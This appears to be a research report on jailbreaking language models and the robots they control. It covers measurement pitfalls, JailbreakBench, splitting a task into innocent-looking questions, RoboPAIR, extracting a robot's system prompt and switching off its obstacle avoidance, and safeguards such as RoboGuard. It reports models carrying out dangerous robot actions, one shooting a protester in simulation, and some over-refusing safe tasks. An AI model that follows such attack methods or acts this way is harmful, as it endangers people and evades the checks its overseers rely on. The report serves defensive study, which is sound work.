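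Pratap and colleagues concluded that defenses can make a model less safe, because SmoothLLM raised the success rate of jailbreaks on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. They suggested that the typing errors it adds hide the cues that would normally make the model refuse. The evidence for harm is weaker than it seems. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't make jailbreaks succeed more often, yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with it. That increase must come from chance or inconsistencies in the tests, and the increase on Phi-4 may too. The finding that the defenses had no clear benefit is more reliable.

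The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense, but not consistently. Four models had refused every single-message prompt. When Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four messages, they jailbroke these models in 5% to 76% of conversations, with the highest rate for DeepSeek-R1. SmoothLLM's proof doesn't cover this case because it treats each prompt separately and assumes the attack relies on a suffix that random changes can damage.

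### What deployed systems use

Pratap and colleagues note that companies running models on their own servers add moderation and abuse detection, which people usually lack when they run a model on their own computer. Developers can combine these with other protections, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving it stricter standing instructions, or checking its answers with a separate classifier. Abuse detection can check for an account that keeps sending variations of the same request, while SmoothLLM processes each submission separately.

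*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two comparisons, one of 19 attacks and nine defenses and the other of nine attacks and nine defenses. Both found that no defense was best in every case. CASCADE therefore selects defenses for separate stages of the system and tests them in combination. Jain and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2023. They considered a perplexity filter too heavy-handed if it rejects every prompt it flags, but suggested that it could pass those prompts to a paraphraser or help identify malicious users.

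## How should jailbreak results be measured and reported?

An attack's success rate depends on the attack itself, which requests the testers send, how the judge decides, how many tries each request gets, and what is in the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user message. The Penn group and its partners built JailbreakBench in 2024 to hold these testing choices fixed.

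### One attack, many scores

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer on 10% of tries, whatever the request, and each try is independent. Testers send 100 requests and count a request as a success if any try works. Rows two to five each change one thing about the first row:

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One try, an accurate judge, a system prompt that stresses safety | 10% |
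| Ten tries per request | 65% |
| A judge that counts a fifth of harmless answers as harmful | 28% |
| 30 of the requests replaced by ones the model always answers | 37% |
| A system prompt without the safety instructions, which doubles the chance per try | 20% |
| All four changes together | 99% |

Published jailbreak results can vary widely with the judge used to score them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. An attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases. It scored 2.7%, the lowest, with a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. The team read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 had merely translated the request back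 into English.

The number of tries affects jailbreak results even without an attack. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when each was sent once. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for 100 answers to each request, the phrase judge counted all 50 as jailbroken and the grading model counted 25.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a published comparison had given attacks unequal numbers of tries. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for GCG, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and GCG had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per response makes a success almost certain. In their own test, sampling 50 answers to each plain request jailbroke Llama 2 on 83% of requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge. A new attack should therefore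 have to beat repeating the plain request the same number of times.

Judges can also favor one model over another. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

If a judge makes different mistakes on two equally vulnerable models, one can look safer than the other even when the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, both models might have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and the judge might be right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%.

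Some requests labeled harmful in jailbreak tests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities from the earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% for that category. Answering one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

### PAIR and the cost of an attack

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model writes a version of a harmful request, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model uses the answer and score to revise its prompt. The team ran 30 conversations of up to three rounds for each request, so the limit was 90 queries. PAIR doesn't need access to the target's parameters, so it works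 on commercial models. A later version, RoboPAIR, targets robots.

The contrast between a 20-query attack and GCG's 256,000 queries made the number of queries worth reporting beside the success rate. An attacker pays for every query to a commercial model and risks attracting attention, so the 20-query attack is a much more practical threat. Readers can also see from the count how many tries an attack had to succeed.

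The PAIR paper averaged queries over successful attempts only, which can make a model that is hard to jailbreak look easy. The average was 23.7 for GPT-4 and 13.7 for an early Claude model, but PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 3% of those to Claude. If every failure took all 90 queries, the attacker used about 120 queries per jailbreak on GPT-4 and about 2,900 on Claude.

### The parts of JailbreakBench

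Researchers from Penn, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI created *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 and took the rest from earlier collections, leaving out duplicates and tasks that no text could fulfill.

Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests help identify defenses that work by refusing everything. The team flags any model or defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

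A public repository stores the *artifacts* of each attack: the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts, the settings and the number of queries. Many earlier researchers had withheld their prompts or tested commercial models that later changed, so others couldn't repeat their tests.

Submitters must label each attack with one of three threat models: white-box, black-box or transfer, where the attacker prepares prompts on one model and uses them on another. The software uses a fixed chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, and a fixed system prompt that attackers may not change. They also may not write the beginning of the model's answer. Answers stop after 150 tokens, and the target model always picks its most likely next token, so repeating a question gains an attacker little.

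Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, judges the answers, and a website ranks the attacks and defenses. Submitted attacks can't use this judge in their search, since the search might favor prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Choosing the judge

To choose a judge, the team collected 200 jailbreak prompts with responses and added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labeled the jailbreak responses, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority label counted as the truth. The table compares six candidates over all 300 examples:

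| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Harmless answers counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

GPT-4 was almost as accurate as Llama-3-70B at judging whether jailbreaks had succeeded, but OpenAI could change or withdraw it. The phrase search used in SmoothLLM's GCG tests was barely more accurate than chance.

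PAIR's scores show how much the choice of judge can matter. The PAIR paper used the same 100 requests and target models as JailbreakBench, but its judge was Llama Guard. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 88% in the PAIR paper and 69% in JailbreakBench. On GPT-4 it was also higher in the PAIR paper, at 48% compared with 34%, but on GPT-3.5 it was lower, at 51% compared with 71%. Llama Guard also guided the search in the PAIR paper, which gave PAIR up to 90 chances per request to find an answer that Llama Guard would wrongly count as a jailbreak. That may explain the higher scores on Vicuna and GPT-4, but not the lower score on GPT-3.5.

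### The first results

The 2024 results are now history, since all four target models are long out of date. On Vicuna, the weakest of the four, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| A popular handwritten template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| A template combined with random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

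The handwritten template failed on every request to the other three models, probably in part because OpenAI had blocked it. The random-search attack succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2 and 78% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 3% and 4% for GCG. It averaged only two queries on Vicuna, but that count excludes the work of preparing the template and the starting suffix.

Without any added defense, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. The other attacks succeeded less often against Llama 2 partly because it tends to refuse requests on sensitive topics, even harmless ones.

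### Objections to an open benchmark

Publishing working jailbreak prompts could help attackers. Chao and colleagues argued that the code for most attacks was already public and that most of the requested information could be found with a search engine. They also showed the prompts to leading AI companies before release and expected developers to train models on them. These are good arguments for publishing prompts for 100 fairly simple requests, but they are weaker for a general template, which an attacker can reuse with a more dangerous request.

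Training on the published prompts creates a second problem, because a model may then do well on the benchmark without becoming safer in general. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), for example, trains a jailbreak detector on examples that include all 100 JailbreakBench requests, then tests it on attacks built from the same 100. The detector's score therefore doesn't measure how well it would recognize a new request.

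A set of 100 is also small. At a measured success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so small differences on the leaderboard could easily be due to chance. Chao and colleagues chose this size to make testing fast and cheap, and said they might add more datasets later.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested the JailbreakBench judge's instructions on 330 answers that were not outright refusals. Human labelers had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. Calculating from Mu's percentages, we estimate that the judge flagged about 85 answers, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real jailbreaks. The errors partly canceled out, so the measured success rate was 26% instead of 22%, but more than a third of the reported jailbreaks were false. Mu ran the instructions on a different language model, so the original Llama-3-70B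 judge might do better.

On a second dataset, the JailbreakBench instructions had the lowest F1 score of the six judges, 81.2%. JADES had the highest, 92.5%, which it reached by splitting each request into smaller questions and scoring the answer to each. JADES's developers had built that dataset, but JADES also came first on the other one. Chao and colleagues had anticipated judge errors. They reserved the right to check submissions by hand and said they would replace the judge if a consistently better one appeared.

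Stored prompts can also make defenses look too strong. The 2024 tests reused prompts that had worked on undefended models, so no attacker had adapted to the defense. Chao and colleagues called this possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and described its results as a lower bound on the worst case. They left attack code unstandardized so that researchers could tailor attacks to each defense. The table's defense scores are therefore useful for ruling defenses out. The 55% attack success rate against SmoothLLM with reused PAIR prompts shows a weakness, but the 0% rate against erase-and-check doesn't show that an adaptive attack would fail.

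### Misuse spread over many harmless-looking questions

JailbreakBench judges one answer to one prompt, but someone can split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a Penn project with Robey at Carnegie Mellon. Their attacker uses a weak model that answers anything to break up the task, sends the pieces to a strong model with safeguards, and has the weak model combine the answers. The study defines *misuse uplift* as the attack's success rate minus the weak model's success rate on its own.

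Measuring uplift requires questions that the weak model can't answer and the strong one refuses. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates. They kept 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused, and finally 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong. They also made a set of cybersecurity questions. The table gives the share of the biology questions that each attack got right, with the best of four ordinary jailbreak methods in the third column:

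| Target model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Task split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting helped most with GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted ordinary jailbreaks. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and answering them correctly takes far less than completing a dangerous project.

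Split questions were also harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks. Llama Guard separated harmful split questions from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.60, or 0.76 after training on similar attacks, compared with 0.71 and 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks. The team tried a *stateful* defense, which keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious queries and judges them together. With a larger Llama model, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker can still switch accounts or hide harmful queries among many harmless ones, which increases false alarms.

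Brown and colleagues restricted access to their questions, although several of them had helped publish JailbreakBench's prompts. The stricter policy fits the different content of their questions. They argue that web searches and unguarded open models can already handle most tasks in older safety tests. That supports publishing JailbreakBench, but it also means that a high score on such a test is weak evidence of how much extra harm a jailbreak would allow.

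### The leaderboard and the dataset in 2026

The JailbreakBench leaderboard no longer keeps up with the strongest models. Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench*, a record of the project's code from around August 2025, lists version 1.0.0 from 2024 as the latest release. Under the submission rules, entrants still submit prompts against Vicuna and Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as options. The project may have been updated since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores have become too close to the limit to separate systems well.

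Researchers still use parts of JailbreakBench. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* repeats some of its experiments on the JailbreakBench requests to check that the results aren't specific to AdvBench. Pratap and colleagues followed the benchmark's method of checking a judge against the majority vote of three people. *JailBound* (November 2026) compares its much larger set of 26,554 test items with five older benchmarks, including JailbreakBench. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) pursues JailbreakBench's original aim of comparable results by turning published attacks into modules that run in one fixed test program.

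### How institutes and companies test now

Government testers now measure the effort needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but every system tested remained vulnerable.

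The time needed to jailbreak a model depends as much on the topic as on the model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the UK AI Security Institute, put it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute also tests safeguards jointly with developers, and reports that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Expert hours are a more realistic measure than a score on 100 fixed requests, but they depend on the experts' skill and tools. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so estimates based on manual work can quickly become outdated.

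The nonprofit FAR.AI measures cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models on weapons and cyberattack requests in July. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, and tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen with expert guidance:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost to find one at random |
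|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers had mostly compared their safeguards with those of their own earlier models, which didn't show how they ranked against competitors. The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, such as PAIR. The two zeros therefore show resistance to common techniques, but a skilled attacker might still get through.

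MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks, published a jailbreak test in October. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes sending each of 264 requests to a model both plainly and in one or more jailbreak versions. The *resilience gap* is the drop in the share of safe answers from the plain requests to the jailbreak versions. It separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary failures, which an attack success rate alone combines. Across eight open models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

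Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, but may also have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Judge errors could also explain the difference, since the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

Maple and colleagues object to JailbreakBench's open release policy because developers can train on public prompts and attackers can optimize against a public judge. They keep their own attack prompts and judge settings private but let approved reviewers inspect them. They are also withholding each model's results for individual types of harm until they can include margins of error.

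## What happens when a jailbroken model controls a robot?

Tests like JailbreakBench count harmful text, which does no damage until a person acts on it. When a language model controls a robot, the robot acts directly on the model's output. The Penn group showed in 2024 that jailbreaks work on such robots, and built a safeguard called RoboGuard the next year. By late 2026, other testers had found that leading models often carry out dangerous instructions without any jailbreak.

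### From an instruction to a movement

In most of these systems, the language model controls the robot through a fixed list of commands (an API) provided by the robot's developer, such as walking a certain distance, sitting down or taking a picture. When a user gives an instruction, the model writes a plan or a short program using those commands. Conventional control software carries out each step, including any motor control, and the robot's sensor readings go back to the model.

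The commands are more detailed in some systems than in others. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models at several levels of detail, starting with direct motor commands. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) needs no command list, because its developers train it to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements.

Unlike an attack on a chatbot, an attack on a robot has to produce output the robot can execute. The output must use commands the robot has, in the right format, for actions that are possible in its surroundings. PAIR, the Penn group's chatbot attack, often failed to produce such output. Instead, it would get the model to write a story about the harmful act, or a program that called a command the robot didn't have.

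Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, adapted PAIR to attack robots, calling it RoboPAIR. They gave the attacker model the robot's command list and examples of harmful actions, and told the judge to consider whether the answer contained code. They added a fourth model, which scores from 1 to 10 whether the robot could run that code. The attack stops when this score and the judge's score are both high enough, or after ten rounds.

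### Three robots and three levels of access

The team chose systems that gave the attacker different amounts of access:

- Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, is open, so an attacker can read all its parameters. It received short video clips of traffic and wrote driving plans, but no vehicle moved.
- The Jackal, a wheeled research robot from Clearpath Robotics, used GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the planner's instructions and the system's design but couldn't change the sensors or the control software.
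- The Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree, accepted only spoken requests, which it passed to GPT-3.5.

The researchers tested each system on seven harmful tasks. Dolphins had to plan acts such as driving into pedestrians or off a bridge. The two robots had tasks such as blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone, hitting a person or finding the most damaging place for a bomb. The researchers tried every method five times on each task, and two experts checked the jailbreaks.

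They compared RoboPAIR with four simpler methods. A direct request states the harmful purpose openly. The "in-context" method follows a refused request with another that asks only for the movements. The other two were a handwritten jailbreak template and the original PAIR. The table shows successes out of 35:

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| In-context | 35 | 32 | 34 |
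| Template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The in-context attack's result matters more than RoboPAIR's perfect score, which drew the most attention. The in-context attack succeeded in 101 of 105 attempts with no automated search. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, says that attacks like RoboPAIR take a lot of computation and need considerable access to the target. This is a fair description of RoboPAIR, which needs the command list. For the Go2, the team got the robot dog's model to reveal its system prompt, which contained the list, then developed the attacks on a copy. Someone who simply asks for the movements doesn't need that computation or access.

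The Go2's list also contained a command that switches off obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the model to use it, and the dog would then walk into whatever was in front of it. A safeguard can't protect against a jailbroken model if the model can turn it off.

### What the perfect scores can't show

The 35 attempts provide less evidence than 35 independent trials would, because results depended heavily on the task. All five of PAIR's successes on the Jackal came from one task, covert surveillance, and it failed every time on the other six. If repeating a task adds almost no information, RoboPAIR's result on each system is closer to seven successes out of seven, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65% on similar tasks.

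The tasks were also staged. In the bomb-delivery task, the robot dog carried no bomb and simply walked a meter and sat down. The tests measured whether the models would refuse, but revealed little about whether the robots could do serious damage. Robey and colleagues acknowledged that none of the three systems could carry out a harmful plan without targeted prompting and suitable surroundings, and that attacking the Jackal or the Go2 required physical access.

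Before publishing, the team sent a draft to leading AI companies and to all three manufacturers. The team argued that publishing attacks on chatbots had led to better defenses, and that attacks on robots needed to be published too, before robots became more capable.

### The same command in a different room

Whether a robot's action is dangerous can depend on the context. Walking a meter and sitting down is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb. In Penn Engineering's account of a 2026 paper in *Science Robotics*, Pappas gives the more ordinary example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

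Refusal training doesn't prepare a model to judge robot commands, because it teaches a chatbot to recognize requests that are harmful almost wherever they appear, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A robot command may have the same wording whether it is safe or dangerous. Suppose driving forward two meters would hurt someone in one scene out of 50. A filter that reads only the instruction would have to either block the 49 harmless movements too or allow the dangerous one. SmoothLLM doesn't help either, because it works by disrupting fragile adversarial suffixes, and a plain request for a movement doesn't have one.

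A model may also refuse a request in words but still produce the commands to carry it out. BadRobot, another set of attacks on robots, exploits such cases. A judge that looked only for phrases of refusal would score them as safe. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), BadRobot's 230 malicious requests exposed weaknesses in three well-known systems that control robots with language models. The survey also cites evidence that text jailbreaks can make common vision-language-action models perform any movement they are capable of, and that the effect often lasts for many steps.

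Most robot makers use the model through another company's service, so they can't easily fix it by retraining it, and that company has little reason to train it for one robot. Robey and colleagues therefore called for safety filters that limit the robot's actions and take its surroundings into account.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran, Robey and their Penn colleagues introduced in 2025, is a filter of this kind. It sits between the model that plans and the software that moves the robot:

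1. The developer writes general safety rules in ordinary language, for example that the robot must not block emergency exits.
2. While operating, the robot supplies a map of the places, objects and people it has detected.
3. A second language model, the *root of trust*, reads the rules and the map and works out what the rules require in this scene. It never sees the user's messages, so a jailbreak prompt can't reach it.
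4. This model writes the requirements in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen.
5. Conventional software checks the proposed plan against these constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software looks for a plan that satisfies them all while changing as little as possible of what the user asked for.

Suppose the map shows an emergency exit in region 4. The second model might write

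G ¬ goto(region 4)

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". If a user tells the robot to inspect region 2 and then park in region 4, the checker can keep the inspection and remove the parking. The user's reasons make no difference, because the checker looks only at the plan.

In simulated and real-world tests with jailbroken planners, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92% to below 2.5% without making the robot worse at safe tasks. It takes little compute to run. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), RoboGuard uses one model call to write the constraints, and the check that follows needs no language model. RoboGuard worked significantly better when the model writing the constraints reasoned step by step first.

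RoboGuard also withstood adaptive attacks designed by the group that built it. This is encouraging, but an outside test would be stronger evidence.

### Where RoboGuard's guarantee ends

The last step resembles a certificate because any plan that passes satisfies the constraints as written, whatever the attacker told the planner. The remaining failures therefore probably come from constraints that the second model omitted or got wrong, much as erase-and-check could be no better than its filter.

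RoboGuard also depends on the robot's perception. If the cameras miss a person lying behind a shelf, the map doesn't include that person and no constraint protects them. Someone may also walk into a region after the check. Constraints on which regions the robot enters don't limit how fast it moves or how hard it grips, so it still needs conventional limits on speed and force.

Attackers may even be able to use the robot's perception to get around the protected model. *Claude топит смартфоны, Gemini машет ножом. Будущее робототехники выглядит всё страшнее* (Antipov, 2026) describes a virtual test in which GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed text on a tablet in the camera's view and picked up a knife instead of the ketchup its user had asked for. The test didn't include RoboGuard, but if a robot copies the text it sees into its map, an attacker could leave a message for the root-of-trust model without speaking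 to the robot.

### Dangerous actions without a jailbreak

In September 2026, Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that evaluates robots, published RoboHarm, a test on a pair of real robot arms. It used no jailbreaks. Three models each received five dangerous instructions 20 times. The instructions included stabbing a baby doll, putting a power bank in water and pouring two chemicals into one cup, where they would form a toxic gas. Several instructions didn't mention the hazard, so the model had to recognize it from the scene.

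Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 97 of 100 trials and completed it in 60. It refused twice on safety grounds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times and completed 34 tasks. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, notes that Fable 5.1 refused the doll task every time, which accounted for all 20 refusals. It never refused on safety grounds when the danger came from heat, electricity or chemicals.

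MolmoAct2, an open vision-language-action model, completed only six tasks. It has no way to refuse in words, and it often failed because it couldn't manage the movement, so a more skillful version could be more dangerous.

RoboHarm used only five scenes and one wording for each instruction. Its records don't establish whether every appliance was switched on or what the containers held. Like the Penn study, it is better evidence of what the models will attempt than of how much damage they would do.

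The newest models may be more careful about open violence. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in control of a simulated delivery robot with a gun among its tools. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester blocking its way, though its only task was to deliver a package. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. But guns are an obvious danger, and RoboHarm suggests that a model can reliably refuse to stab a doll and still put a power bank in water.

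### Newer attacks and safeguards

Researchers have started to build shared jailbreak tests for robots, like JailbreakBench for chatbots. *RoboJailBench* (2026) covers 18 categories of security risk, compares four attacks and two defenses, and scores usefulness as well as security. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) studies how one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions to the rest of its team, a threat that single-robot tests miss.

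Other safeguards act at different points. SELP also uses temporal logic but applies it while the model writes the plan. SafePlan screens the request first, then checks the plan against conditions that must hold before and after each action. Closer to the motors, VLSA uses a mathematical safety limit to keep a VLA from hitting objects. In their *Science Robotics* paper, Pappas and his coauthors recommend checks at several stages, along with explicit rules in the system prompt and training data about which actions are safe.

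LEASH, from November 2026, combines several of these checks in one system. A separate model checks the user's instruction, then each planned action, and checks again just before some irreversible steps, such as pouring a liquid or opening the gripper. It uses new camera images for each check, which reduces the problem of an outdated map. The tests used RoboRisk, a set of 92 virtual tasks and 13 for a real robot arm. Without LEASH, the six leading models tested caused harm or created a danger in 9% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the setting.

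With LEASH, four of the models caused no dangerous situations on the real arm. Each safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks (85%) and left the rest unfinished. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that the arm is safe, since a system that causes a dangerous situation in a fifth of tasks would still get through 13 without one about once in 18 tries. Of the other two models, GPT-6 Luna still made dangerous mistakes in 13% of virtual tests, and Grok 4.7 created dangerous situations in 38% of the real-arm tasks. Both had trouble controlling the arm's movements, and Antipov notes that some dangerous movements during long operations go unchecked.

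Some models in the RoboRisk tests also became so cautious around people that they failed at safe tasks. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, found that safeguards on forceful movements reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies. A care robot has to touch people to help them, so its developers can't make it safe by forbidding contact. Lindahl (2025) describes a study by researchers who want independent safety certification for robots that rely on language models, like that required for aircraft and medical products.

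## What do the TRAILS institute and the ASSET center contribute?

The Maryland and Penn researchers also belong to organizations that try to make AI trustworthy. Maryland leads the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which is federally funded and spans four universities. Penn's engineering school runs the ASSET center (AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy), where Amazon funds many of the doctoral fellowships. Both organizations feature well-known robustness papers on their websites, but did not necessarily fund the research.

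### What TRAILS set out to do

TRAILS began in 2023 with a five-year, $20 million award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contributing. It was one of seven new AI institutes that shared $140 million. Maryland's partners are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University.

Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, directs TRAILS. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), he says people "overtrust" AI when they rely on it for things it can't do, and "undertrust" it when they avoid systems that would help them. The institute wants people to trust a system as much as it deserves.

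TRAILS research has four parts. Katie Shilton of Maryland leads research on involving affected people in AI design, and Goldstein leads research on algorithms. At George Washington University, David Broniatowski studies how people make sense of AI systems, and Susan Ariel Aaronson works on governance. NIST helps develop measurements, test beds and certification methods.

Involving affected people often means asking them what they need before building anything. One project asks young people, parents and teachers what they think AI literacy is, then uses the answers to plan lessons. Robustness research raises similar questions. For example, when a school decides how strict its AI-text detector should be, its students have at least as much at stake as the engineers who built the detector.

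### Where the seed money went

TRAILS gives small "seed" grants to new collaborations, which are then expected to find outside money. The first round gave just over $1.5 million to eight projects. The total had fallen to about $750,000 for seven projects by the third round, in July 2025, and to about $515,000 for five in August 2026. A five-year award has less left for new projects as it nears its end, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean a budget cut.

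Three of the projects in Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* come close to the subjects of the Maryland and Penn papers:

- Adam Aviv, Jan Tolsdorf and Michelle Mazurek are building open-source software that lets people and organizations test a language model for properties that matter to them.
- Four Maryland researchers planned public competitions in which people look for biases and safety problems in AI models. They want to know whether taking part changes how much people trust the models.
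- Valerie Reyna, Sarah Edelson and Robert Brauneis are studying how potential jurors decide whether an AI-generated work is too similar to a copyrighted one. They vary whether the two works share surface details or only an overall feel.

The copyright project addresses a question that Goldstein's group could not settle with similarity scores: whether people would consider two works substantially similar.

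The 2026 projects have less to do with attacks and defenses. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research* (Ventsias, 2026) describes studies of how people talk about trust, how local governments apply AI principles, and how to rebuild trust after an AI failure. Another team is creating a public health certificate with help from students. The most technical project aims to make the vision-language models in drones faster and more reliable when the light changes or an obstacle appears.

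Goldstein, Feizi and Huang aren't named on any of the 12 projects in these two rounds. In March 2026, TRAILS also announced 11 awards of up to $25,000 each for community projects, according to GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026).

The seed grants can lead to much larger ones. A first-round project on AI tools for teachers led to further grants, including $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations to improve mathematics teaching.

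### Papers TRAILS features and papers it paid for

TRAILS's *People* page lists Goldstein as a co-principal investigator and Feizi and Huang as members, so the institute includes researchers on all three sides of Maryland's dispute over AI-text detection. It has publicized both Goldstein's watermark and Feizi's success in breaking watermarks.

The profile of Goldstein, TRAILS's *Volpi-Cupal Endowed Professor of Computer Science*, features five papers, including the award-winning text watermark and both studies of copying by image generators. All five first appeared between October 2021 and May 2023, before the NSF award started on June 1, 2023. The institute therefore can't have paid for the original research, although it may have supported later revisions. The dates don't show whether it helped pay for newer work, such as the Binoculars detector.

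Feizi's profile features his paper on the limits of AI-text detection. That paper's acknowledgments list two other NSF awards and a separate NIST grant, along with the Army, the Navy, DARPA, Meta, Capital One and Amazon, but not the TRAILS award.

Members need these other funders because the institute has little money per person. Its award of $20 million over five years comes to $4 million a year. Split equally among the nearly 60 people TRAILS lists on its main team, that would be less than $70,000 each per year, before counting students or the universities' overhead.

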